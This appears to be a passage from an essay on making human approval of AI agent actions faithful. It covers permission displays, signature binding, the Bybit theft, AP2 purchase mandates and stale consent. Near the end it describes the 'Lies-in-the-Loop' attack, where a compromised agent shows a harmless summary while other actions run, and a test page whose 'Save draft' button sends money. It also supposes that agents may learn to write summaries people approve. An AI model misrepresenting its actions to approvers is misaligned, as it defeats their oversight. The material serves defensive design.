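Real readers do worse. Kaufman and colleagues found that incomplete plain-English comments misled the programmers in their study. The researchers supplied those comments, so the study measured the harm a bad translation does, but not how often a language model would produce one. A designer would have to measure that rate for the particular model and notation, using specifications with planted errors.

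A second formal language can sometimes expose a problem that a translation into English would hide. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task about two words, where the instructions did not specify what should happen if the second word was empty. Most of the specifications a model wrote in one formal language required the answer "true" in that case, while most of those it wrote in another required "false". Anyone who looked at only one language would have seen mostly agreement and thought the question was settled.

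The researchers found this case while examining results by hand, and they do not establish how often such a disagreement reflects a real ambiguity. They suggest asking the user about the disagreement, which would supply examples for a system like TiCoder.

### Which displays improved judgement

The tests of these displays measured different things, and only some of them bear on whether an approver would make the right decision.

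| Display | People | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of effective permissions (Reeder and colleagues) | 54 | Correct final permissions | 33% to 42% from the grid alone, 70% with new rules as well |
| Examples that separate readings (Fakhoury and colleagues) | 15 | Correct judgements of code, and mental effort | 40% to 84% correct, with less effort |
| Plain-English comments (Kaufman and colleagues) | 86 | Correct judgements of assertions, and confidence | No overall gain in accuracy |
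| Samples of data and inferences from it (Harkous and colleagues) | 210 | Willingness to accept permissions | 39% to 16% with inferences |
| Drawing, questioning and testing (Monteiro and Das) | 14 | Participants' own ratings of how well the rules matched their intent | 4.85 out of 5, with no comparison group |

The strongest evidence that a display improves judgement is for separating examples, although it comes from only 15 programmers working on short functions. The grid helped people notice some problems but did little to improve their overall accuracy until the rules changed too. The studies of inferences and of drawing show that a display can change what people choose or say they want, but not whether it helps them tell good permissions from bad ones.

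Testing predictability requires a step that an ordinary usability test leaves out. After the worker has read the table and rejected the empty folder, a researcher could cover the screen and ask her whether the assistant may open a sick note in /finance, or delete a photograph of a receipt when a scan of it remains. If she can't answer, she has judged the examples she saw without learning the rule behind them.

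Many users of coding agents already see a preview in the form of a plan. A controlled test of such previews would give people plans for realistic errands, some harmless and some with a planted loophole or an unnecessary permission. It would randomly add a permission table, an example of a bad result that the text allows, both, or neither. The test would need the harmless plans because, without them, the most frightening screen would seem to work best. It would also have to be larger than most of the tests above. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of bad plans that people catch would require about 150 people in each group, assuming the usual statistical standards and one decision per person.

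## Keeping what is shown the same as what is carried out

Suppose the worker sees both results on her screen, rejects the empty folder and approves the plan that leaves one copy of each of the 26 documents. That is a good decision based on what the screen showed, but the assistant acts on stored instructions that the screen only describes. If the description is wrong, or the instructions change after she clicks, the assistant will do something she never approved.

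A faithful display must therefore meet a fourth condition besides truth, completeness and predictability. Once a person approves an action, the system must carry out the action it showed, and ask again if anything that matters has changed. People who work on digital signatures have struggled with this condition since the 1990s.

### What you see is what you sign

To sign a document digitally, software reduces its data to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines the hash with a secret key that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature against the data with a matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even a comma.

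A successful signature check shows that someone with the key signed exactly this data, but it doesn't show what the signer saw. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, two of the company's leaders, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998 for this missing guarantee.

In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) "intrinsically wrong", because people see one of several possible representations of the bits they sign, not the bits themselves. For example, a contract might give a payment date as 03/04/2027, which a reader in London would take to mean 3 April and a reader in New York 4 March. Software that writes out the month could show either date. The signature would be valid in every case because the signed data is the same.

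Soderstrom (2014), in *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents*, proposes signing the visual impression, which would at least settle what the document looks like. But a payment system can't act on a picture, so other software would have to read the date from it and could read it differently from the signer.

Josang and Alfayyadh point out in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a compromised or faulty device can wrongly make someone liable for a document, or wrongly free them from liability. If screens can't be trusted, a victim can't prove that the screen showed something other than what was signed, and a dishonest signer can claim that it did.

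Many signers never see the data they sign. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* describes how people in Estonia sign documents online with their identity cards. The company requesting the signature sends only a hash, which the card signs. This "blind signing" is convenient for both sides, but the signer has to trust that the hash belongs to the right document.

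An approval click usually proves even less than a signature. A log entry such as "user approved plan 17" may show which plan the assistant's software had stored under that number, but the worker could have been looking at an older version.

### Bybit, 21 February 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large reserve in a "cold" wallet, one with its keys held offline, and at least three people had to approve any transaction from it. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reports that on 21 February 2025 the approvers approved what they believed was a routine transaction. Their screens showed a legitimate-looking transfer to the intended destination, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

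According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, their signatures in fact authorised replacing the wallet's contract, the program that decides who can move the money. The new contract let the thieves empty the wallet. CoinGeek quotes Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, as writing that the signing message "was to change the smart contract logic" of the wallet.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) report in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the wallet lost 401,347 units of the currency ether. The FBI valued the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

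All three signatures at Bybit were valid. Requiring several approvers helps most when their mistakes are independent. If each of three approvers independently missed a false transaction one time in ten, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But the Bybit signers all relied on the same wallet software to show them the transaction, so one false display could mislead all of them.

CertiK reports, citing Zhou, that the true data for the malicious transaction reached a second screen, on the signers' Ledger devices, which are small pieces of hardware that hold the signing keys. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, cites an expert's account that the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details there. Verifying them is often hard because such devices show a contract instruction as a long string of characters that few people can interpret.

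One remedy, which wallet makers call clear signing, is for the device itself to translate the instruction into words. "Replace the program that controls this wallet" would have looked nothing like a routine transfer. But somebody has to write an accurate description for each kind of instruction, and the device needs a way to check that a description is trustworthy. Signers can also compare the hash on the device with one that a separate computer calculates from the transaction they intended. This requires no translation, but a busy signer may check only the first few characters.

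### Why it works for an amount and a payee

European banking law has a narrow version of the binding condition, called dynamic linking. It applies when a bank asks a customer to confirm an online payment, for example in an app. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to generate a code specific to both. If either changes, the code is no longer valid.

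A bank could do this by calculating the code from a secret key and the two values:

code = f(secret key, amount, payee)

Suppose the worker confirms a payment of €120 to her accountant. If someone changes the amount to €1,200 on the way, the bank recalculates the code, gets a different one and refuses the payment. The European Banking Authority notes that the regulation doesn't require a particular technical method, so the code doesn't have to come from the payer's own device.

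The rule works well because the payer usually knows the amount and payee in advance, can read them in seconds, and would notice if either were wrong. Most of the harm a single payment can do also depends on these two values, and the bank's test is simple because they either match or they don't. But the rule can't help a customer who has been tricked into wanting to pay a fraudster, because she sees the amount and payee she expects, and the bank makes the payment she approved.

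Batches of payments are already harder. The regulation requires the code to be specific to the batch's total amount and to the payees. A question submitted to the EBA describes the industry's concern that one batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, which nobody will read on a phone. Individual amounts can also change without affecting the total. If the worker approves €900 for the accountant and €100 for a courier, and someone swaps the amounts, a code tied only to the total and the two payees would still match.

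Clause (b) in the worker's specification, "no two files in that folder are identical", is harder still. A code calculated from its wording would prove that nobody had edited it, but emptying the folder would still satisfy it. A bank checks whether a payment equals what the customer approved, whereas for an open-ended task, software can only check whether the action satisfies the approved text.

The assistant could instead ask her to approve an exact plan that lists the accountant's address, the hash of every attachment and the 14 files to delete. Software could then check each action against the plan. But the assistant has to search the folders before it can write the plan, and this check wouldn't stop it from opening the payslips during that search.

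### Approving a purchase in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the current release to 28 April 2026.

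AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how the user pays for it. Each can be closed, referring to one finished basket, or open, setting conditions for a later basket. A user who is present approves closed mandates. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, they approve open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones itself when it finds a basket that meets the conditions.

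AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys a pair of shoes:

| | Finished basket | Intended purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One pair of gold SuperShoes, women's size 9 | The same product code, quantity one |
| Shop | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant only |
| Price | $199 | Up to $200 |
| Delivery and returns | Standard shipping, 30-day returns | No condition |
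| Time | Now | Within an hour |
| Who signs for the final purchase | The user | The agent |

An open mandate can also list several acceptable products or shops, restrict which card the agent uses, and allow repeat purchases within a total budget. The shop and the payment companies check the final basket against these conditions with ordinary software, and the screen on which the user approves a mandate must not use a language model either. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions on a web page from taking over an agent, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker.

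These protections are strong against an agent that departs from a signed mandate, but they don't ensure that the mandate matches what the user meant. The shopping agent drafts the mandate, and how it works out what the user wants is outside AP2's scope. The agent has to repeat back what it thinks the user wants to buy, so the user can correct a mistake that shows up there.

One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The standard conditions cover products, shops, prices and dates, but not distance from a stage. The agent could list the codes of suitable seats if it knew them, and developers can define new conditions. Without either, two seats at the back for $990 could satisfy every condition the user signed. The shop can insist on asking the user if it is unsure it can meet the request, but a shop with bad seats to sell has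 little incentive to ask.

Even the shoe example has smaller gaps. The open mandate gives the product's title as "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" but includes the size only in the product code. If the approval screen shows just the title, the user signs for a women's 9 without seeing the size. The documentation also defines price limits as whole numbers of cents, yet one example sets a maximum of 100.50, apparently meaning dollars. If the screen treated the shoe limit of 20000 as cents and a shop's software mistakenly treated it as dollars, the user would see $200 and authorise $20,000.

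AP2 describes the signed mandates as evidence of what the user saw. By the reasoning behind "what you see is what you sign", they are evidence of what the user's key signed, and someone would still have to establish what the screen displayed. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the card standards body EMVCo is working on a related record, which would let shops, banks and card networks see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. They don't routinely exchange this information today.

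### When the facts change after approval

An approval can also go wrong while everything in it stays the same. Suppose the folder contains two identical scans of a hotel bill:

1. At 10:00 the worker approves deleting the second scan.
2. At 10:05 a colleague notices the duplicate and deletes the first scan.
3. At 10:10 the assistant deletes the second scan, as approved.

The assistant deleted the right file, with the right contents, and nobody had withdrawn the approval, but the firm lost its only copy. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem "stale consent" and argues that approval should attach to an action's effect. Deleting the file at 10:00 would have removed a spare copy, but by 10:10 it would destroy a record. The paper's tool, EffectGuard, finds the effects of risky actions by trying them in a dry run.

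The approval therefore has to include the facts it depends on. UT Austin's *Authorization Boundaries* gives a teaching example in which someone approves publishing a make-up quiz. The approval lists the course, quiz, student, and opening and closing times, and includes a hash of the questions. It also requires that the quiz is still unpublished and that nobody has attempted it. The worker's approval would similarly need the condition "an identical copy still exists".

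Checking the condition just before acting isn't enough, because the colleague could delete the first scan between the check and the deletion. The check and the action have to happen as a single step that nothing can interrupt. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates a more basic failure with live AI models. One session read a file and asked for approval to change it. While that request waited, another session obtained approval and saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, the software confirmed that the permission was still valid but didn't check whether the file had changed, and it overwrote the newer version. The paper reports only one run, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

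Human review lengthens the time between checking a request and carrying it out. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent nine of its 10 budgeted credits. While a person reviews a request to spend one more, another one-credit request goes through. If the person then approves the first request and the software relies on its earlier check, the team spends 11 credits. The software can prevent this by checking again after the person answers or by reserving the credit during the review. Otherwise, the more carefully someone reviews a request, the more likely it is that the facts have changed by the time they answer.

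An approval should also work only once. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the approval to pay an invoice counts as used as soon as the system starts to pay. If the system then crashes, it can't reuse the approval, which avoids paying twice but may mean asking the user again. The approval also becomes invalid if someone blocks the vendor before the payment.

Strict conditions create more prompts for the worker to skim. If any change to /finance/travel cancelled the approval, for example, a colleague who saved a lunch receipt there would trigger one. A designer therefore has to guess which facts matter to the worker. Software can check only the facts it has access to. If the accountant has joined a competitor and nobody has updated the contacts file, a standing rule for sending receipts will still pass every check.

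### When the assistant writes the summary

Many approval prompts include a summary of the action, often written by the agent that proposes it. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out that in that case the person approves the agent's account of the action. An attack called Lies-in-the-Loop exploits this by making a compromised agent show a harmless summary while something else runs.

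The summary can mislead even without an attacker. An agent that has misread a request will probably repeat the misreading in its summary. If its training rewarded finished tasks, and it couldn't finish a task when a person refused approval, the training may also have favoured summaries that people approve.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative the team built for agents that use a web browser. One of their test pages has a button labelled "Save draft" that actually sends 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary prompt takes its wording from the button and asks whether the assistant may save a draft. Their software ignores the label and reads the form the browser is about to submit. It then shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount in a part of the browser that the page can't alter, and warns that the user never mentioned this recipient.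 After approval, it compares the outgoing request with what the user approved, and stops it if the recipient or amount has changed.

Between 68% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the card, depending on the language model, and none succeeded with it. The card blocked no legitimate tasks, although the agents completed only 78% of them. However, the approvers were simulated, so the result shows that the card gave a diligent user the information needed to refuse. Real users may not use that information, just as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command shown on the screen.

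When ordinary software generates the text from the action itself, the agent can't soften it, the same action always produces the same words, and engineers can test the software once instead of checking every summary. But such text tends to describe an action's parts without its meaning. "Delete IMG_2041.jpg" is exact, but the worker may not know which receipt that is. A form field that reads "plan: 7" may start a yearly subscription, and only the website's owner knows that. Irshad and colleagues' software also compares text to decide whether the user mentioned a recipient, so it can miss a paraphrase or raise a needless warning.

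If the assistant emails the accountant a travel summary that contains the worker's salary, a description of that one action won't mention the salary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the user's original restriction word for word, next to the exact action that monitoring software recorded and one statement of the steps' combined effect. Each part of that statement should link to the events that support it, and the screen should show where evidence is missing. In this case the worker would see "Don't share my payslips" beside "This summary contains your July salary, copied from your payslip".

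Writing that second sentence takes judgement, so a language model may have to do it. A separate model that hasn't worked on the task is less likely to defend the plan, but it may be misled by the same web page or miss the same problems as the first model. Choosing a model from a different company may not help, since such a verifier caught no more faults in Sion and April's experiment. The worker can check the sentence by following the links to the evidence, if she takes the time.

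A dry run can show effects that neither the command nor a summary makes clear, such as which files "python3 setup.py" would change. But the program might behave differently in a test environment, or download new instructions between the dry run and the real one. A dry run on the worker's computer also can't show what the accountant will do with the email.
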